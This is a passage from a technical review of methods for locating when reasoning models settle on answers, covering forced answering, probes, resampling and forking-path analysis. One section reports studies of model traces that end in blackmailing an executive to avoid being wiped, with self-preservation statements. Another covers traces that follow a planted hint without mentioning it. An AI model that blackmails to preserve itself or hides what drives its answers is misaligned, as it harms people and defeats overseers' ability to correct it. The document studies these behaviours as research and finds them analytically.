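The study's filters on questions, described earlier, removed traces in which reasoning was unnecessary or added little confidence. Another filter is needed because the study reads only the first token of each answer. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, the answers 49, 40 and 420 all begin with the token "4", so a high probability for "4" is weak evidence of which answer the model favours. Scalena and colleagues therefore discard any trace that, at some cut, gives a different answer with the same first token as the final answer.

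This affected about 9% of all traces, but 51 of gemma-4-26B's 90 AIME traces. That model often gave its final answer as a written-out sum, such as 21 + 56 − 7 = 70, which starts with the same token as an intermediate guess of 21. Its AIME position is therefore based on the other 39 traces.

The filters also complicate the comparison between models, because they left a different set of questions for each one. Scalena and colleagues measured each model only on questions that it could not answer without reasoning and that passed the token filter. They conclude that where the commitment step falls depends more on the model than on the task, since gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer much earlier in its traces than gpt-oss-20b did. The gap is wide enough that the filters may not explain it.

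### Corrupting numbers on either side of the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME traces, moving a chosen percentage of them up or down by 1 to 5, and then forced a greedy answer. In one condition they kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the remaining part.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, damage after boundary | Answer unchanged, damage before boundary |
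|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

They take this as evidence that the sentences after the boundary have little or no effect on the answer. I think the results support a weaker claim. If the model ignored those sentences, changing their numbers would never change the answer, but at 50% corruption the answer changed in 28% of runs. Some of those changes may come from damaged copies of the answer itself, as Garcia found in worked solutions that end by stating the answer.

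The two conditions differ both in the position of the damage and in how much usable text the model has left. When the damage comes after the boundary, the model still has an intact prefix that was enough on its own to produce the answer. When the damage comes before the boundary, the cut has also removed every later sentence from which the model could have recovered the right number. Corrupting the early numbers and leaving the later sentences in place would show how much of the gap the missing sentences explain.

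Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that comparing greedy answers misses shifts in probability that leave the top answer unchanged. This affects their boundary less than their labels of which answer the model held, because they locate the boundary from a probability. They also note that the suffix pushes a model to commit to an answer when it might have continued reasoning, so the results concern the answer it would give if stopped at that sentence.

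### Why a greedy continuation from a greedy trace shows nothing

One could avoid the suffix by letting the model continue greedily from each prefix until it answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that this test has only one possible outcome if the trace was itself greedy.

Let $x$ be the question and $r_1,\dots,r_T$ the tokens of a greedy trace, including the final answer. Greedy decoding means that, for every $t$ from 0 to $T-1$,

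$$r_{t+1}=\arg\max_v P(v\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_t)$$

If we cut a greedily decoded trace after any $k$ tokens and resume greedy decoding, the model receives $x,r_1,\dots,r_k$. This is the same text from which it first generated $r_{k+1}$, so it generates $r_{k+1}$ again. The same argument applies to each later token, so every prefix leads to the same remaining trace and the same answer.

The proof makes no assumption about how the model reasons, so the test is passed both by a model that needs every line of its working and by one that had its answer before writing the first word. A researcher who plotted the answer against the position of the cut would get a flat line from step 0, and could easily mistake it for evidence that the model committed to its answer immediately.

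The argument requires identical text before and after the cut, and a computation that gives the same result each time. Adding an answer suffix or altering a step violates the first requirement, because the model then continues from text that never occurred in the trace. A forced answer can therefore differ from the trace's answer even when both are decoded greedily.

The argument also partly fails for sampled traces. Suppose a sampler picked something other than the top token at positions 40 and 90, and the top token everywhere else. If the trace is cut after any token from 40 to 89, a greedy continuation follows the trace up to token 89 and departs at token 90, so all fifty cuts produce the same text and the same answer. A greedy continuation from any later cut reproduces the rest of the trace, including its answer. The answer can therefore change only when the cut moves past token 40 or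 token 90. At low temperatures the sampler rarely departs from the top token, so long stretches of agreement are guaranteed in advance.

### Log-odds over a fixed set of answers

Zhang and colleagues keep the greedy trace but read probabilities from it. They fix a set of possible answers and specify one or more wordings for each. The score of a wording $y$ at a given prefix is its log-probability, added up over its tokens:

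$$S(y\mid \text{prefix})=\sum_j \log P(y_j\mid \text{prefix},y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

If an answer has several wordings, they add the probabilities of those wordings before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, the difference between the two scores gives the log-odds, which convert directly into a probability:

$$\delta=S(\text{yes})-S(\text{no}),\qquad \tilde P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}}$$

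Suppose at some point the wording for yes has a probability of 0.02 and the wording for no has 0.005. Nearly all the remaining probability belongs to other text, such as the next line of working. The log-odds are $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, which corresponds to 80% for yes between the two wordings. So $\delta$ measures a preference between the listed wordings, and that preference can be strong even when the model is very unlikely to write either.

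Their commitment step is the first token position before the answer appears in the text where the leading answer is the one the model eventually gives, $|\delta|$ is at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88), and the leading answer doesn't change afterwards. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on whether the sum of four numbers is even, using a five-line template with the answer on the last line. The answer appeared after 43 tokens on average, and the model's preference had settled an average of 17 tokens earlier (the median was 10). Before settling, the leading answer changed about four times per trace.

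The template accounts for part of the 17 tokens, because its fourth line states whether the total is even or odd, which reveals the answer before the verdict line where it is measured. This explanation doesn't apply to the other task, which asks whether one sum is larger than another. There the preference settled 31 tokens before the verdict, which came about 37 tokens into the response, so the model favoured its eventual answer almost from the start. The model was right only 84% of the time, and in eight of the wrong responses the preference had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens early, so the log-odds track the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct.

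A higher threshold shortens the lead but does not remove it. At $\delta=8$, or odds of about 3,000 to 1, the preference on the even-sum task still settled 14 tokens before the verdict.

The method requires a list of possible answers. If the list has more than two, a researcher must also decide whether "settled" means that one answer remains the most probable, that it leads the runner-up by some margin, or that the whole distribution is concentrated. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with more than two answers to future work. An open-ended mathematics problem may have no usable list, which is a good practical reason to decode a forced answer greedily.

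### One trace, several commitment steps

Suppose a trace has six steps and the question has two possible answers. After each step, a researcher records the probability of the model's final answer, which is also the correct one.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Log-odds | −0.41 | −0.20 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.73 | 3.48 |

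The top answer changes at step 3, the largest rise in probability comes at step 5, and the probability passes 0.9 at step 6. Rules from published studies, applied to these seven readings, therefore give three different locations:

| Rule for the commitment step | Study | Step |
|---|---|---|
| First greedy answer that is correct | *Drop the Act* | 3 |
| Greedy answer correct here and at every later cut | *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* | 3 |
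| Largest rise in confidence | Scalena and colleagues | 5 |
| Final answer leads with a probability of at least 0.88 and keeps the lead | Zhang and colleagues | 6 |

These results are all valid. The final answer became the most probable one at step 3, but its lead was so small that the choice was close to a coin toss. Step 5 changed its probability the most, and that probability came close to 1 only at step 6.

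Even which step has the largest rise depends on the scale. In probability, it is step 5, which adds 0.30 while step 6 adds 0.12. In log-odds, it is step 6, which adds 1.74 while step 5 adds 1.53. Log-odds give more weight to changes near certainty, so a study that uses them will tend to find later commitment in traces like this one.

The choice also affects any figure calculated from the location of the commitment step. *Drop the Act* measures how much of a trace is padding by dividing the number of steps after the commitment step by the total number of steps minus one. For this trace, padding is 60% with commitment at step 3, 20% at step 5 and 0% at step 6. A trace that never yields the correct answer scores zero by convention, so a low average can mean either little padding or many failures.

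The first two rules in the table agree here only because the final answer never loses its lead. On real traces they can give very different results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* forced greedy answers to addition problems from successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one experiment with 100 problems, two of these versions answered 98% and 99% correctly with no reasoning, 17–22% with two-thirds of a reasoning trace, and 89–96% with the complete trace.

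A model that could do the sum at the start may give a wrong answer partway through because the interrupted trace contains a half-finished column of digits, and the suffix draws out an intermediate number instead of the total. The model presumably did not lose the ability and then regain it. If the empty prefix counts as a cut, nearly all of these traces are counted as committing at step 0 under a first-correct rule, but late or never under the stricter rule. In a related experiment with four- and six-digit sums, at most 19% of traces in any group had a stable correct answer by the halfway point, and at most 44% by the 80% point.

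### Sampling one answer at each cut

Now suppose that the researcher samples one answer independently after each step of the six-step trace, instead of taking the top one. Under a "first match" rule, the commitment step is the first at which the sampled answer equals the final one. It falls after step 3 only if the answers at steps 0 to 3 all miss:

$$0.60\times0.55\times0.52\times0.48\approx0.08$$

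So in 92% of runs the first match comes at or before step 3, and in 40% it comes at step 0, before the model has written anything. A rule that requires the answer to match from step 3 onward has the opposite problem. All four remaining answers must match, and the chance of that is

$$0.52\times0.55\times0.85\times0.97\approx0.24$$

For the same trace and the same probabilities, the median commitment step is 1 under the first-match rule and 5 under the "matches from here on" rule. Cutting the trace more finely widens the gap, because each extra cut adds another forced answer that could match by chance, which can move the first-match step earlier, or fail to match by chance, which can move the stricter rule's step later.

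Greedy answers avoid this noise, but they give the same result whether the top answer has a probability of 0.52 or 0.97. It is better to estimate the answer distribution at each cut, by sampling many answers or reading the probabilities directly, and apply the rule to those estimates.

### Dependence with and without sampling noise

Measurements of reasoning dependence have the same problem. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, both with and without its reasoning. Greedy decoding gives A both times, but two independently sampled answers differ with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3=0.42$. A researcher who counts changes between sampled answers would report a dependence of 0.42, even though the reasoning has no effect on the answer distribution.

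If the reasoning moves the probabilities of A and B from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.48 and 0.52, the greedy answer switches from A to B every time. The measured dependence is then 1, although only 0.04 of the probability has moved.

Mehta compared a sampled answer after reasoning with a greedy answer without it, which has a similar problem. If the model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, both with and without reasoning, the two answers would differ 30% of the time even if the answer didn't depend on the reasoning.

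One remedy is to compare the distributions themselves. If $P$ is the answer distribution with reasoning and $Q$ the one without, the total variation distance is

$$\frac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 in the first example and 0.04 in the second. When the options are letters, a researcher can read both distributions from the model's next-token probabilities without sampling any answers.

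The other remedy keeps the sampled answers and subtracts the disagreement that sampling alone produces. The chance that one answer drawn from $P$ differs from one drawn from $Q$ is

$$D(P,Q)=1-\sum_a P(a)Q(a)$$

Two answers drawn from $P$ differ with probability $D(P,P)=1-\sum_a P(a)^2$, and likewise for $Q$. Subtracting the average of these two baselines leaves

$$D(P,Q)-\frac{D(P,P)+D(Q,Q)}{2}=\frac12\sum_a\big(P(a)-Q(a)\big)^2$$

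because the ones cancel and the remaining terms form a square. The result is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. With two answers it equals the square of the shift, so the first example gives 0 and the second gives $0.04^2=0.0016$. Taking the square root brings the second back to 0.04.

Both baselines are necessary. Suppose that reasoning raises the probability of answer A from 0.7 to 0.9. Answers with and without reasoning then differ 34% of the time, and repeated answers without reasoning differ 42% of the time. Subtracting only the 42% gives a dependence of −0.08, but dependence can't be negative. Repeated answers with reasoning differ 18% of the time, so the average baseline is 30% and the corrected figure is 0.04, the square of the 0.2 shift. The chance baseline in Lanham and colleagues' paraphrasing test applies the same idea to only one side of the comparison.

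### Probes of hidden states

Greedy answers and log-odds both come from the model's output probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations (hidden states), here to predict the final answer from a prefix. It needs no suffix, and once it is trained, running it at every token takes little compute.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with forced answers on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. To force an answer, they cut the trace short, asked for an option letter, and converted the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities. As a third measure, they had another language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the reasoning had reached.

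On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a general-knowledge test, the probe and the forced answer both predicted R1's final answer well from the beginning of the trace, long before the reader could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarised each comparison by how much faster the text reader's accuracy grew than the other method's, with zero meaning that they rose in step:

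| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For both large models, a readout of internal activations and a readout of output probabilities give the same result for which test has more reasoning after the answer is available.

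This agreement does not hold in the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. On MMLU-Redux, the probes for these models became more accurate over the course of the trace while the accuracy of forced answering stayed flat, so the gap between them grew. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forcing prompt may be the cause, because the model would not have written that text itself. If so, forced answering understates what these models have computed. Alternatively, the probe may detect something other than the answer the model would give.

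*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) provides evidence for that second possibility. Just before a model names a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, even if the model is about to reject the candidate. In tests on two model families, probes fitted just before such mentions recovered the upcoming candidate far more accurately than the final answer. Accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion first stated it and 0.857 one token before. In a planned test with a different model, task and type of probe, however, the final answer was recovered more accurately than the upcoming candidate.

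This is a good reason to distrust a probe that becomes accurate shortly before the text names an answer. I doubt it explains the early results on R1. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe began with at least 90% confidence in the final answer and never fell below that. In one example, the model worked through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed steady. If the probe had been detecting the next option to be named, its prediction should have switched from one option to another.

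*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also argues that an answer can be decodable before the model is committed to it, and contrasts its probes with the forced answers that collapsed mid-trace. The distinction is sound, but the experiment does not test it directly, because no probe recovered an early answer that the model then failed to give. The successful probes decoded carries, the digits passed from one column of a sum to the next. Probes for the digits of the answer scored 19–23%, below the 25% from always guessing the most common digit.

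A more direct check is to stop the trace where a probe indicates that the answer is settled, then have the model answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence, which kept 97% of R1's accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. But they took the answer from the probe, so the result does not show that the model would have given the same answer.

Scalena and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop each trace, then forced a greedy answer. On MATH-500, stopping at the first sentence that the probe marked as settled kept 89% of full accuracy and saved 39% of the reasoning tokens. Waiting for five such sentences in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. They trained the probe on labels produced by forced answering, so it is not an independent check on where the commitment step occurs. It also found the exact sentence in only 27% of gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces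 and 4% of Qwen3-14B's.

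## Letting the model continue from a partial trace

Forced answering shows what a model would answer if it had to stop partway through its reasoning. A researcher can instead let the model continue by keeping a prefix of the trace, sampling many rollouts from it, and counting how many end in each answer. The counts estimate the answer distribution at that prefix. Repeating this with the next sentence added to the prefix and comparing the two distributions gives the effect of that sentence. Researchers call this resampling. It needs stochastic decoding, because a greedy continuation of a greedy trace only reproduces the trace.

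### Scoring a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to score sentences throughout a trace. They sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences. At each sentence they sampled 100 rollouts, and they analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

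For a sentence $S_i$, one set of rollouts starts from a prefix that includes it. The other set starts from a prefix that ends just before it, so the model writes some replacement $T_i$ and carries on. Let $A$ be the final answer with the sentence and $A'$ the final answer without it. Resampling importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two answer distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A')\,\|\,p(A)\big]=\sum_a p(A'=a)\,\ln\frac{p(A'=a)}{p(A=a)}$$

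The KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the right answer has probability 0.4 without the sentence and 0.9 with it, and there is only one wrong answer, the divergence is 0.75. Swapping the two distributions would give 0.55, so the order matters. If an answer appears without the sentence but never with it, the divergence is infinite, so with finite samples a researcher also has to choose a small correction to the counts.

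The trouble with this score is that the replacement often repeats the original. Say the model rewrites nearly the same sentence in 90% of rollouts, and the right answer keeps its probability of 0.9 in those. In the other 10% the model writes something different and the probability is 0.4. Overall the right answer then has probability 0.85 without the sentence, and resampling importance is only 0.012. Counterfactual importance keeps just the rollouts in which the replacement differs in meaning:

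$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big]$$

In the example, this restores the 0.75. To compare the sentences' meanings, Bogdan and colleagues used a small model that turns each sentence into a vector. They counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors was below 0.8, the median for pairs of original and replacement sentences.

The filter makes the estimate less precise. In the example, it leaves 10 of 100 rollouts, and a probability of 0.4 estimated from 10 rollouts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the score becomes unreliable with so few rollouts.

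### Why plans overtake calculations

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o label each sentence by its function, then compared counterfactual importance with a score from forced answering. To compute that score, they appended an answer suffix at each sentence, sampled 100 answers, and again took the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the sentence. Sentences that carry out calculations scored highest under forced answering, while those that set out a plan, express doubt or backtrack, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier," scored highest under counterfactual importance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on R1's outputs, showed the same pattern of counterfactual importance on the same problems.

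The same trace can produce both rankings. Suppose a model is equally likely to try method X, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, or method Y, which does so 20% of the time. Before it chooses, 55% of rollouts end correctly. The sentence "Let me try X" raises that to 90%. The calculation that follows hardly changes the figure, because almost every rollout from that point would have included the same calculation anyway. Under forced answering, "Let me try X" has little effect because the model has no result yet and must guess. The forced answer improves only once the trace includes the calculation.

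Forced answering finds the sentence at which an answer becomes available, while resampling finds the one at which it becomes likely. A study that uses only one of these methods to identify "the step that determined the answer" could pick a step many sentences away from the one the other method would find.

One of the real traces follows this pattern. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model begins by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20, but the leading 6 needs only three. The share of rollouts ending in the right answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. At sentence 13 the model switches to converting the number to decimal first, and the share jumps. The conversion takes until sentence 33, and the model reaches 19 only around sentence 41. Forced answering did not show that sentence 13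 was important.

Noise is unlikely to explain why plans score higher. KL divergence is never negative, so sampling error inflates it, most of all when the filter leaves few rollouts. Calculations are among the sentences the model repeats most often, so the filter should leave them fewer rollouts than plans and their scores should be inflated more, yet they still score lower.

Resampling can also measure how much one sentence changes the probability that a later sentence, or something close to it, appears. In a trace about counting the digits on page numbers, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a specific later sentence, which announces a step-by-step recheck, by 0.32. To check these links, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how far the probabilities of later tokens moved. The two methods'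 estimates of which sentences affect which correlated positively in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention isolates direct effects while resampling includes indirect ones, so the estimates shouldn't match exactly, but correlations this low give only modest support for any individual link.

### Content that comes back

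When a sentence is removed from a trace, the model may write it again a few sentences later. Counterfactual importance checks only the immediate replacement, so it can score a sentence as unimportant even though the model still writes it later.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how persistent a sentence's content is. Their procedure resamples from the sentence's position and searches the new text for the closest match. If the match is close enough, it moves to that match and resamples from there. The number of rounds before the content stays away is the sentence's resilience. They then defined a stricter score, which they call counterfactual++ importance, using only rollouts in which nothing similar reappears anywhere:

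$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A'\mid T_j\not\approx S_i\ \text{for all}\ j\ge i)\,\|\,p(A)\big]$$

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a test scenario from Anthropic in which an AI system working for a company learns from emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, sampled 100 rollouts per sentence at temperature 0.7, and had another model classify the outcomes.

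Sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the outcome, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. Counterfactual importance, a simpler measure, was about the same for every type of sentence.

The stricter score is less reliable for plans, because a rollout that ends in blackmail will nearly always state a plan for it somewhere. Keeping only rollouts with no such statement therefore removes most of the blackmail, whether or not the deleted sentence had any influence. This is less of a problem for statements about survival, since a model can write a threatening email without one. Macar and colleagues call their self-preservation result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation influences the models internally.

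### Text the model would not have written

Many tests of whether a model depends on its reasoning insert text from outside the trace. Lanham and colleagues had a second model write the mistakes, and Swaroop and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts. Macar and colleagues tested whether the origin of the text matters. They inserted sentences into the blackmail traces that expressed ideas such as doubt, ethical concern or a pause. These sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, they sampled sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

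Foreign sentences usually had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model had written for that context had larger and more consistent effects, and for some of the intended meanings they eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions and in a related scenario about whistleblowing.

They also classified the text immediately around each insertion. The table gives percentages for blackmail and for mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence and kept to its plan.

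| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Same model, same prefix | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored its own text less than half as often as foreign text, but its own text changed its plan only slightly more often. In mathematics, the model ignored its own sentences most often, and handwritten sentences changed its plan most often. It is therefore reasonable to warn that foreign text understates dependence on the trace in decisions like the blackmail one, but these results don't support that as a general rule.

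The comparison may also confound a sentence's origin with its content. A sentence written for the context can refer to a specific idea, as in "However, that's speculative", while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. Some of the extra effect may come from this specificity, and a researcher could write specific sentences by hand too.

### Forking points

Resampling at every token instead of every sentence shows how abruptly an answer distribution changes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced this method as forking-path analysis. It starts from one base trace, usually a greedy one. At each position $t$ it takes every possible next token $w$ with a probability of at least 5%, appends it to the prefix, and samples rollouts from there. If $o_{t,w}$ is the answer distribution among rollouts that begin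 with $w$, the distribution at position $t$ is

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid\text{prefix})\,o_{t,w}$$

They applied it to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks, and sampled 30 rollouts for each alternative token. They then used a statistical model to divide each series of distributions into segments and test for abrupt changes between them.

One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Rollouts from the first part of the trace most often gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the greedy trace began the name Mia Sara, and almost all rollouts from that point gave her as the answer. In another trace, the most probable answer depended on a seemingly trivial difference, whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

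At least one abrupt change appeared in 63% of traces for a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% for the general-knowledge test MMLU, 27% for GSM8K and 0% for a coin-flip puzzle. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that sampling would get through the whole base trace without picking a token that greatly shifts the answer distribution (by at least about 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). The average chance was between 0.13 and 0.33 on every task, including 0.20 for the coin-flip puzzle. A greedy trace can therefore show no abrupt change even though sampling would probably leave it for a different outcome.

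Another experiment in *Thought Branches* gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it, removed the hint from the question, and sampled 100 rollouts from each successive prefix. The share of rollouts giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace instead of jumping at one point, so the largest-rise rule would be uninformative here.

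### How many rollouts, and where

Small samples create forks of their own. If an answer has probability $p$ and a researcher samples $S$ rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

At $p=0.5$, the standard error of the estimated probability is 9 percentage points for 30 rollouts, 5 for 100 and 1.6 for 1,000. If the true probability stayed at 0.5 throughout a trace of 144 sentences, with 100 new rollouts at each sentence, the largest rise between neighbouring sentences would typically be about 18 points from noise alone.

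In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested how much this noise contributes to the jagged curves in such studies. They generated greedy base traces for 100 multiple-choice questions and sampled rollouts from them at temperature 1, starting at every token for Llama-3-8B and at every sentence for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on R1's outputs. The reference data had 200 rollouts per alternative token. The disagreement between independent sets of rollouts was almost exactly inversely proportional to the square root of the set size. When they increased the number of rollouts to 1,000 for two questions, the curves became smooth except at a few forking points.

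If neighbouring positions mostly have the same answer distribution, a researcher can pool their rollouts. *Forking Fast* first looks for abrupt changes in the distribution, then averages within the segments between them, giving more weight to nearby positions. With Llama-3-8B, sampled at every fourth token, this smoothing made 30 rollouts per position about as accurate as 100 without it, and 5 as accurate as 25. With 100 rollouts per position, smoothing did not improve accuracy at that spacing.

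Smoothing helps least around large, abrupt shifts in the distribution, where a study of step location most needs the help. It improved accuracy near forks when these were defined as shifts of at least 0.10 in total variation distance between neighbouring positions. The advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20 smoothing was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. Wide spacing also blurs forks. With 30 rollouts, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.159 when sampling every sixteenth, and at that spacing the analysis effectively missed the fork. A sensible compromise is to sample the whole trace sparsely first, then sample densely, without smoothing, around any apparent fork.

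There are other reasons for caution. The method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48–64% of the time on the questions used to develop it, so the team recommends using only the point estimates. The rollouts were short, at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the reasoning model. In one reasoning-model example, the fork is the point after which rollouts stop reaching an answer, which may reflect the length limit more than a change in the favoured answer. The team also discloses that an autonomous AI agent, Silico, carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The team has released the code, so others can check the result.

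### One trace and one temperature

Each of these curves describes only one base trace and the traces that branch from it. In the example of the two methods, the planning sentence would have a different score if the base trace had chosen Y, and there would be no such sentence if the trace had never considered X or Y. A greedy base trace may also be unusual, as in the Mia Sara example.

The rollout temperature also affects the measurement. If a fork has two possible tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, a rollout takes the less likely one 20% of the time. At temperature 0.6, which Bogdan and colleagues used, that falls to 9%. This changes the answer distribution before the fork, and therefore the measured effect of taking either branch, even though the prefix is the same.

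Researchers can't easily repeat these measurements with more traces and temperatures, because each trace requires so much sampling. The 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* have about 2,900 sentences in total, so 100 rollouts per sentence would mean nearly 290,000 rollouts. Forking-path analysis used about a million tokens for each base trace from GPT-3.5. The reference data for *Forking Fast* took 1.77 billion tokens for 200 traces, or almost 9 million each.

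Macar and colleagues instead used many traces and sampled only one rollout from each sentence. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé. Because a single rollout gives almost no information about a sentence's effect, they grouped similar sentences across traces and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions after each group.

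The effects were small but interpretable. For one résumé, the sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points, presumably because it set a lower bar than hiring. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because earlier text had already settled the decision. A simple correlation between sentences and answers would have ranked that sentence near the top. This design estimates the effect of a type of sentence across traces, but it cannot locate the step at which the decision was settled in any particular trace.

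### Whether an answer comes back

A test that needs less compute cuts each trace only once. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) cut traces after 75% of their tokens, sampled one continuation from each, and checked whether it reached the original answer. It used five reasoning models, three mathematics contests and a set of olympiad-style science questions, and included only problems on which a model gave both right and wrong answers.

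Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and test. For gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, the rates were 95.5% for correct answers and 61.7% for wrong ones. The narrowest gap was 45.0% against 37.5%, and the widest was 75.6% against 15.3%. Iwase and colleagues use this to improve majority voting by giving more weight to answers that come back. The weighted vote typically needed less than a quarter of the tokens to match the best accuracy of an ordinary vote.

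Part of the gap would exist even if the prefix had no effect. Suppose 60% of traces on a question reach the right answer and four wrong answers get 10% each. A fresh trace would then repeat the right answer 60% of the time and any given wrong answer 10% of the time. The gap also appears on problems that a model solves less than half the time, but the right answer can still be the most common answer on those problems. To show that correct reasoning is more stable, one would have to compare each rate with the rate for fresh traces.

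The figures still help locate the step at which the model settles on an answer. When gpt-oss-20b continued from 75% of the way through its AIME 2025 traces, it reached the same answer again for 87.8% of correct answers but only 42.6% of wrong ones. The first figure fits reasonably well with the findings of Scalena and colleagues, who kept only traces that came to favour the correct answer and found that this model had often settled before that point. More than half of the wrong answers could still change with a quarter of the trace left. A study that keeps only correct traces will therefore probably report earlier commitment than the model shows overall.

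### Dependence as shared information

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define dependence without reference to any single trace. They use conditional mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another when a third is already known. For a question $q$, a trace $R$ and an answer $A$, it is

$$I(A;R\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(A\mid q,R)\,\|\,p(A\mid q)\big]\Big]$$

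where the average is over the traces that the model would write for that question. For a single step it works the same way, with the prefix as part of what is known. It is then close to an average of resampling importance over all the sentences the model might have written at that point, with the two distributions in the opposite order.

In the earlier model that writes A or B and then yes or no, the mutual information between the first token and the answer is 0.12. That figure is an average of the divergences after each first token, which are 0.07 after A (the token in the greedy trace) and 0.19 after B.

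Liu and colleagues then split dependence according to what the text itself presents as support. Let $R_A$ be a minimal set of steps from which the answer follows, and $R_{\text{rest}}$ the other steps. The total divides exactly:

$$I(A;R\mid q)=I(A;R_A\mid q)+I(A;R_{\text{rest}}\mid q,R_A)$$

Liu and colleagues count the first term as faithful and the second as unfaithful. Suppose a trace works out that eight glasses cost \$40 and eight more cost \$24, and concludes that the total is \$64. Those two prices are enough to derive the total. If an earlier aside, "the answer is probably 64", makes the model even more likely to write 64 given both prices, that increase belongs to the second term. They apply the same split to how each step depends on the steps before it. They also separate steps that lead to the answer from detours, so a trace can be both faithful and inefficient. In their experiments,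 unfaithfulness at the answer was associated with greater uncertainty about the next prediction, but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

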